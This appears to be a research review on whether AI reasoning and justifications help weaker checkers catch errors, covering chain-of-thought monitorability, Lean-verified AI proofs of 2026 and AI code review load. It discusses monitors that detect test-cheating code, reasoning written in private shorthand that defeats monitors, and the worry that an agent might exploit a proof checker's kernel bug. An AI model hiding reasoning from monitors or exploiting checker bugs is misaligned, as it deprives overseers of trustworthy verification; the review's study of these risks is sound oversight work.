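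Justifications helped the language models more. When the models had to reply at once, they were right 55.0% of the time without a justification and 84.8% with one. Their verdicts agreed only moderately with the students', so they are a rough substitute for human checkers.

### Can a weaker model carry on from here?

Roytburg and colleagues test whether a weak model can use a reasoning trace to solve a problem, rather than asking it for a verdict on the trace. They take a trace that led to a right answer, cut it off after the first few per cent of its steps, and have the weak model try to finish the problem from there. They repeat this with longer and longer portions. If the trace skips something that the weak model can't supply, the extra text won't help it.

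Their main score, first-order transfer utility, averages the weak model's accuracy over all the cut-off points:

transfer utility = (1/n) × [μ(x₁) + μ(x₂) + … + μ(xₙ)]

Here μ(x) is the weak model's accuracy after it has read x% of the trace. If its accuracy at four cut-off points is 20%, 40%, 70% and 90%, the score is 55%. If its accuracy stays at 20% until it has read the whole trace and then jumps to 90%, the score is 37.5%.

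A trace that opened with "The answer is $60" would do very well on this score. The researchers therefore report a second one, which measures how evenly the successes are spread:

evenness = −[h(x₁) log h(x₁) + … + h(xₙ) log h(xₙ)] / log n

Here h(x) is the share of successful cases in which the weak model first got the answer right at point x. With four points, the score is 1 if a quarter of the first successes come at each point, and 0 if they all come at one point.

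Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition maths, law school admission puzzles and graduate-level science questions. The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th in transfer utility. Nvidia's OpenReasoning-32B came eighth in accuracy and second in transfer utility. The correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 means exactly opposite rankings. Controlling for trace length hardly changed the correlation.

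This tendency has large exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking was third in accuracy and first in transfer, while Magistral-Small was seventh in accuracy and last in transfer. The correlation between the 12 models' overall ranks in the published table is only about −0.17. The results don't support the idea that capability improves legibility, but they also don't establish that capability reduces it.

Longer traces generally transferred better. Gemma-3-12B's traces averaged 686 tokens and ranked seventh, while OpenReasoning-32B's averaged 5,716 and ranked second. Training a model to reason briefly may therefore remove steps that a weaker reader needs.

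### From finishing a problem to finding a mistake

A trace that helps a weak model reach the right answer may not help it notice a wrong one. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by asking weak models to judge complete traces. Some traces contained the models' own mistakes. In others, a larger model had inserted a wrong answer partway through and carried it to the conclusion, keeping the length within 15% of the original.

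On competition maths, the weak checkers' precision (the share of the traces they flagged that were wrong) correlated strongly with transfer utility, at 0.90 for inserted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. The checkers also caught more of the errors in traces from models with high transfer utility.

On the law school puzzles, higher transfer utility was associated with fewer false alarms about inserted errors, but not with more errors caught. On the science questions, no benefit remained after the researchers controlled for length. They suggest that a small model can recheck a line of algebra but can't derive a missing chemistry fact from the text it is given.

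The checkers found inserted errors more easily than the models' own errors, especially for GPT-OSS-120B. Their score, which combines precision with the share of errors caught, fell from 0.83 on inserted errors to 0.47 on that model's own errors. On the smaller GPT-OSS-20B's own errors, the score was 0.63.

These are correlations across about a dozen models, so they don't show that training a model for transfer utility would make its errors easier to catch. Current training probably doesn't encourage transfer utility, because the scores from the two reward models tested were almost unrelated to it.

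A weak model may also succeed by copying the answer. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave partial traces to weaker models. When the weaker models had to answer competition maths problems immediately, 94.5% of their first successes came only after the trace had stated the answer. When they could continue reasoning, 88.1% of first successes came before the trace stated the answer. Roytburg and colleagues also let weak models continue reasoning, and their rankings stayed broadly similar when they left out portions containing the answer. Copying therefore probably doesn't explain their main result.

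### Why other measures give better marks

The same models look much more legible by some measures. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to score traces from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether a person could follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contained all the reasoning needed). GPT-OSS-120B got 99.7% of the possible points for legibility and 96.7% for coverage.

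One example in their marking guide is to find the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets full marks for legibility but only 2 for coverage, because it doesn't explain where 25 came from. Writing out the full calculation without naming Pythagoras's theorem gets 3.

The judge also passed a useful test. When Emmons and colleagues deleted paragraphs or important steps from good traces, the coverage marks fell.

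But a strong judge can fill gaps that a weak model can't, without detecting that anything is missing. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that their judge's ability affects which steps a trace can skip and still get full marks. They also marked only traces that led to right answers, so high marks don't show that a reader would catch a wrong answer.

A model's illegibility score can also depend on how the model is run. Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) reported an average illegibility score of 4.3 for DeepSeek-R1 on science questions. A later post, *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, repeated the experiment with a copy of R1 hosted by a different company. The average fell to 2.3, and the model gave more correct answers. About a fifth of the original traces had scored 7 or more, but none of the new ones scored above 5. In a reply, Jose called the post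 convincing and accepted that a faulty set-up had affected the R1 results.

A reader who follows a trace can also reach a wrong answer. *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer* (Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar, 2026) uses "verifiability" to mean how often a second model reaches the same conclusion as the first after reading its reasoning. Verifiability averaged between 80% and 97%, depending on the benchmark, but it includes agreement on wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues report that an earlier version of the study found no correlation between verifiability and accuracy.

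The researchers then had the first model insert an error into its own reasoning. On questions that the second model could answer alone, the corrupted version led it to a wrong answer between 28% and 49% of the time. Llama3.1-70B was misled more often than the smaller Phi4-14B on all four benchmarks. However, the prompt told these models to use the reasoning provided, so they had less reason to question it than a checker would.

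### What theory can and cannot settle

Information theory helps to explain why a complete trace may still be hard to check. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, study monitors that read a model's reasoning to predict something about its output, such as whether its code cheats on a test. Let X be the question, Z the reasoning and Y the fact that the monitor wants to know. If δ is the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains by reading Z as well as X, then

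0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

where I(Y; Z | X) is the information that the reasoning adds about Y. If that is 0.02 (on this scale, a fair coin toss carries about 0.69), the monitor gains at most √0.04, or 20 percentage points. The formula gives a ceiling, and a real monitor may gain much less.

Anwar and colleagues trace the shortfall to two kinds of error. An information gap occurs when the monitor can't tell from the reasoning what the model will do, perhaps because the model writes in a private shorthand. An elicitation error occurs when the monitor would misjudge the output even if it could predict it exactly. The weak checkers' trouble with graduate science resembles an elicitation error, because they couldn't tell from the model's answer whether it was right.

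The theory is less informative about ordinary justifications. Y depends only on the question and the output, so an ideal checker who could see the output would need no reasoning. Justifications matter because real checkers have limited knowledge and time.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, ask whether stronger reasoning must become harder to read. They prove that rewarding only the final answer puts no limit on how far a model's language can drift from people's. They define this drift as

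drift = average over questions of KL(human text ‖ model text)

where KL measures the difference between two probability distributions. It grows without limit as the model gives less and less probability to text that people would write. A further theorem holds that any fixed limit on drift also limits the reward a model can earn.

Sullivan and Koller's theorem doesn't prove that readable reasoning reduces accuracy. To earn the maximum reward, a model must put all its probability on one answer. Drift then becomes infinite, even if the reasoning stays in plain English, because people would sometimes give other answers. Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift can come entirely from the answers, though they argue that on problems most people get wrong, the reasoning or its meaning must change too. They also say that the theorem doesn't show how much drift practical training requires. The legibility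 tax in prover-verifier training is more direct evidence that making reasoning readable reduces accuracy.

### Newer models

The models that Zhu and colleagues and Roytburg and colleagues tested as writers are older and weaker than the best models of late 2026. Comments on more recent work suggest that more capable models still don't automatically write more readably. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system that attempts open mathematical problems. Several mathematicians found its proofs dense and said they would need expanding for readers outside the subfield. The system's developers had aimed mainly for correct solutions.

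*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports that AI proofs tend to derive results from foundations where a mathematician would cite a known theorem. This style was stable across models and repeated runs. Such a proof may show more steps than a human one and still be harder for specialists to read, because it doesn't cite the theorems they would recognize.

Sullivan and Koller point to similar complaints about everyday writing. An online tool translates "Claudish", the style of Anthropic's Claude models, into plain English. In their example, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" becomes "Only owners can merge." These reports are about style and don't measure how many errors readers miss.

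*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 more recent models as checkers, giving them an image, a question and an answer, with or without an explanation. An ordinary explanation cut the share of wrong answers the models rejected from 42.4% to 29.7%, and the share of right answers they rejected from 23.3% to 12.6%. The explanations mostly made the models more willing to accept answers, with no clear change in their ability to tell right from wrong.

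Two of the judges rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5% to 67.7%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 28.1% to 38.5%. Stronger checkers may be better at resisting plausible text, but Luna was misled on a separate set of questions.

Checkers can also guard against misleading explanations by consulting the evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study in which people could easily consult source documents. They often used the documents to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading, and explanations did not make them rely more on wrong answers.

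### A test that a developer could run

A developer who wants to know whether a new model's explanations are easier to check than the last one's could combine the best parts of these studies. Both models should solve the same problems, starting with ones that both get right. Otherwise the newer model's errors will come from harder questions, and its justifications may look worse than they are. The test would have five parts.

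1. **An answer-only baseline.** Some checkers see only the answer, and others see the justification as well. This guards against giving the justification credit for verdicts that the checkers could have reached without it. As in the proposed experiment on finer steps, the developer should report missed errors and rejected right answers separately.

2. **Planted errors.** The developer puts the same mistake into both models' solutions, such as 182 for 192 in the baker's problem, and carries it through to the answer. This ensures that there are enough wrong answers to count, even from a model that is nearly always right. A smaller set of each model's own mistakes should accompany them, since GPT-OSS-120B's natural errors were much harder to find than planted ones.

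3. **Deleted steps.** The developer removes a necessary step from some correct solutions and asks the checkers whether anything is missing. If they rate the damaged version as highly as the original, they are filling the gap themselves or not reading closely. Their approval of the undamaged solutions then reveals little about whether those solutions show enough.

4. **Checkers of several strengths.** These should include small and large language models and people with different amounts of training. A strong checker may not notice gaps that would stop a weaker one, and a model may have learned to satisfy one particular checker. People are essential if people will use the justifications.

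5. **A time limit.** Given long enough, a capable checker can ignore the justification and solve the problem, as Zhu and colleagues' students may have done. A limit also exposes padding, which costs nothing to a checker with unlimited time. Trying both a short limit and a longer one would show whether the result depends on haste.

The developer should keep the test out of training. Emmons and colleagues give the same advice about their own scores, because a model trained to raise its score may learn to do so without becoming easier to check.

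The newer model passes if its justifications help checkers catch more planted errors than they catch when shown only the answer, without making them reject more right answers. If only the strongest checkers improve, the model's answers have become easier to check only for those who need the least help.

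## Is a machine-checked proof enough, or must a person follow the argument?

A proof assistant is a program that checks a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every line follows by fixed rules. It checks even the steps a human reader might skim or accept as obvious, so padding and confident wording can't get a bad proof accepted. In 2026, AI systems began to produce machine-checked proofs of famous theorems, and some of these proofs are far too long for anyone to read. Mathematicians disagree about how much such a proof is worth if nobody can follow it.

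### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013, is the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Authors don't have to start from those foundations each time, because a new proof can cite any of the nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

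An author writes a statement in Lean and then a proof, which can be terse. To prove that the baker's trays hold 192 rolls, the author can write an instruction that amounts to "work this out", and Lean runs a search program that tries to build the missing steps. If the search fails, Lean reports an error at that line. An author can leave a gap while drafting by writing "sorry", but Lean then lists the gap among the theorem's assumptions.

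The completed proof goes to the kernel, a small part of Lean that checks it against the rules of logic. A mistake by the search program, or by an AI that wrote the proof, does no harm as long as the kernel rejects the result. But the kernel can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that there was a brief spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof, though Breitner has not seen one try this unless someone asked it to.

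The usual protection against a bug in a proof checker is to export the proof and run it through several checkers written by different people, since they are unlikely to share the bug. Breitner created con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

Lean therefore comes close to perfect soundness, but it is far from complete, because it can't accept a correct argument until someone has translated the argument into Lean's language. Translation used to take a lot of work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. AI can now do much of this work in days.

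### What a person must still check

Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as properly written but will reject any attempted proof.

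A statement that is too easy is more dangerous than a false one. Suppose the author means to require a, b and c to be greater than 0 but types "less than" by mistake. No natural number is less than 0, so the statement applies to nothing, and Lean will accept a very short proof of it. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that an author can also redefine the natural numbers or the operations on them, which can make an unrelated statement look like Fermat's.

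An expert can usually catch such mistakes in a two-line statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. According to Buzzard, one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes over 10,000 lines. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's formal statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, about 5,600 of which contain the crucial definitions.

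Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on that list. He thinks the best evidence for the statement being right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is reasonable for one kind of mistake, because a definition that left out a real group would make the list incomplete and the theorem false. But a definition that was too loose could add extra groups to the list without breaking the proof.

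The formal proof may also differ from the written proof published with it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the Lean proof of OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof can still establish the theorem, but a reader can't rely on it to confirm a doubtful step in the written proof.

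### How long formal proofs are

The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the informal proof it translates. It is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who created Automath, an early language for machine-checked proofs. Around 2000, the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk compared several formal texts with their informal originals and found a factor of about four.

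More recent proofs vary enormously in length. The table's first three rows use figures from Hales, and the last uses Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

| Theorem | Lines of formal proof | How people produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | About 500,000 | By hand, in about 20 work-years |
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions | About 500,000, later cut to 200,000 | With AI, in 2026 |
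| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | With AI, in 11 days in 2026 |
| Generalized Riemann hypothesis | About 17 million, later rewritten in 76,000 | With AI, in 2026 |

The two papers that completed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995 fill about 130 pages. At 40 lines a page, the formal version is about 2,500 times as long. That ratio greatly overstates how much length is added by spelling out the steps in those papers, because they cite many earlier results that the formal proof may have had to include.

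The factor is much smaller for the Riemann proof. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which works out to at most 68 lines of Lean per page. At 40 lines a page, the Lean proof is less than twice as long as the written versions, but only because they were also far too long to read.

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems that was less than a two-hundredth as long. So the length of a formal proof depends heavily on how economically its author writes. Sernau also posted a "readable edition" in Lean, written for people rather than for the program, with about 300,000 lines, roughly four times as many as the compact one.

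### How people checked the AI results of 2026

In January, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle solved number 728 on a website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They produced a machine-checked proof in Lean, which a mathematician then translated into ordinary prose so that more people could read it. Erdős had worded the problem loosely, and Lean could not be used to determine what he meant, so users of the website had to work it out.

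First Proof, a challenge from February, relied on human experts to judge written proofs produced by AI systems. A group of mathematicians published ten research questions they had already answered and kept their answers encrypted for about a week. OpenAI at first thought its answer to the second question was probably right, but changed its mind after the organisers and other mathematicians commented.

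Reading every proof became much harder after 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Buzzard counts 722 papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that the model had tried. OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and to have solved special cases of another 27%.

The release included a complete Lean proof for 42% of the problems. But four days later, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics. Only ten proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

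The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code and shared a sign error, the kind of mistake a proof assistant catches. However, Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem. Buzzard had no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail, but in mid-November people had still not done them for many of the papers.

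The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, received much closer attention. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on it with Claude for months. On 20 November, Alpöge released 175,187 files of Lean code and no readable paper. Volunteers checked them against four questions that Buzzard had published eight days earlier:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
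2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did, and they all produced the same exported proof.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
4. Is the proof valid? Several independent checkers accepted the exported proof, which hypothetical malicious code in the original files could not affect.

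The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which expressed full confidence in the result. An audit in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it contains no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Rubinstein ran another checker on the 1,484,729 declarations behind the theorems and found no errors.

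A human proof released on the same day shows how much slower reading can be. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months, according to Torres, while volunteers had needed only about a day to certify a proof that nobody could read. Within about eight hours of the draft's release, several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

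### Correct proofs that are hard to read

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three new AI-assisted results by how well people have "digested" them. The Euler result ranks first because it has both a readable proof and a Lean version. The Navier–Stokes result is second because its paper has a clear general strategy but it still needs a professionally written proof. The Riemann result is last because it existed only in Lean.

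Rubinstein has begun to explain the Riemann proof in a 265-page guide, written with several AI models. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen assumptions, none of which it proves outright. It would fail as a proof on its own, but it is much more useful alongside a machine-checked proof, because the theorem doesn't depend on the guide and readers can study the main ideas before anyone has filled its gaps. However, they can't assume that Lean has confirmed any of the thirteen assumptions unless someone has matched that assumption to a result in the code.

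OpenAI's October papers were written in ordinary mathematical prose, but they were still hard to follow. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a commentator who found most of them "hard to read, even by experts". The commentator asked why OpenAI had not used Claude to improve the writing, as someone else had successfully done for one result. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised to improve the exposition in future releases.

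Terence Tao has said that AI has broken the link between good writing and good mathematics. A clear, well-organised paper used to be some evidence that its author understood the subject. Now a model can write a polished account of a false proof, or a correct proof that is almost unreadable, so readers can't rely on the writing to decide what to take seriously.

### Certification or understanding

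People who think a machine-checked proof is enough can point to how mathematicians already behave. In September, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it. Torres reports that after the Riemann announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available. A researcher who only needs to know that a theorem is true can use it without understanding the proof.

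Long before AI wrote any proofs, mathematicians relied on some that no one person could fully absorb, as Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, spans thousands of pages and decades of work. He argues that what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, has changed before and will change again.

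He was answering *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They fear that AI companies will produce true-or-false verdicts faster than people can develop the ideas behind them. The signatories write that companies often rush to announce solutions, without time for a proper write-up that isolates the new methods and credits earlier work.

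Tao (2026) used the Navier–Stokes problem as an example before it was solved. The problem is whether smooth flows described by the equations always stay smooth. Engineers already know from experience where their simulations work, so the answer would not transform weather forecasting. Much of the problem's value lay in the ideas mathematicians might develop while solving it. Tao feared that an AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

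If a proof no longer shows that its author understands anything, mathematicians may need to reward understanding directly. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving academic credit for a new and compelling "motivated explanation", much as mathematicians have for a new proof. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), who specialize in formal proof, are generally optimistic about AI but warn that a badly managed rush to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage.

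Nguyen agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding. He thinks mathematicians can work out what an AI's proof means after it appears, as they do with difficult human proofs. The main disagreement is whether people will do that work once the problem is solved. The Riemann proof gives some reason for optimism, since it had a draft guide within two days and a much shorter version within five. But it is one of the most famous results in mathematics, and hundreds of lesser results may not attract the same effort.

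If the only question is whether a theorem is true, a machine-checked proof is better evidence than a person's reading, provided someone has checked that the formal statement says what was intended. This doesn't apply to claims that nobody can state formally. A pharmacist can use a proof assistant to check that 18 × 15 = 270, but not to check whether 15 mg per kilogram is the right dose.

### How STOC rations its reviewers' attention

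STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now asks authors to show that they understand their papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the change to AI, which lets people write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The previous two conferences each received about 800 submissions. The 99-member committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules.

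The committee limited each author to five submissions. It also made the papers public and ended anonymity, partly so that authors would have to stand behind finished work. Authors and reviewers may use language models if they disclose how.

Each STOC submission also needs a 20 to 30 minute video of an author explaining the work. AI may help with the slides, but the author must appear and give the talk. Under the *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, whatever its technical merits, so a correct proof may not be enough for acceptance.

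Making the video takes the author some time, which should discourage people from submitting work they have barely read. It is a weaker test of understanding, because an author can rehearse a script that a model wrote and nobody asks questions. The cap may have discouraged some submissions, but STOC's public list still has 1,665 papers, about twice the earlier number and almost 17 for each committee member.

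### Tests and human review in software

Software developers also combine automatic checks with human judgment, but the checks are usually much weaker than a proof. A test runs a program on particular inputs, while a proof can cover every input. A program for the baker's problem could pass a test with 16 trays of 12 rolls and still fail when the café takes more rolls than the baker has. Developers therefore usually ask another person to review a change before merging it into the shared code.

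With AI, code changes are much faster to write than to review. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 surveyed reviewers said they had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI heavily more than how reviewers treat AI's work.

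*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed changes rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

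If these figures all cover the same periods, people reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. When people reviewed AI-written changes, they left about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to approve and merge them. The company kept up by letting some changes skip human review, and late in the study it began letting an automated system approve changes.

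The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is some evidence that quality did not fall, but developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and human reviewers now checked a smaller share of the changes.
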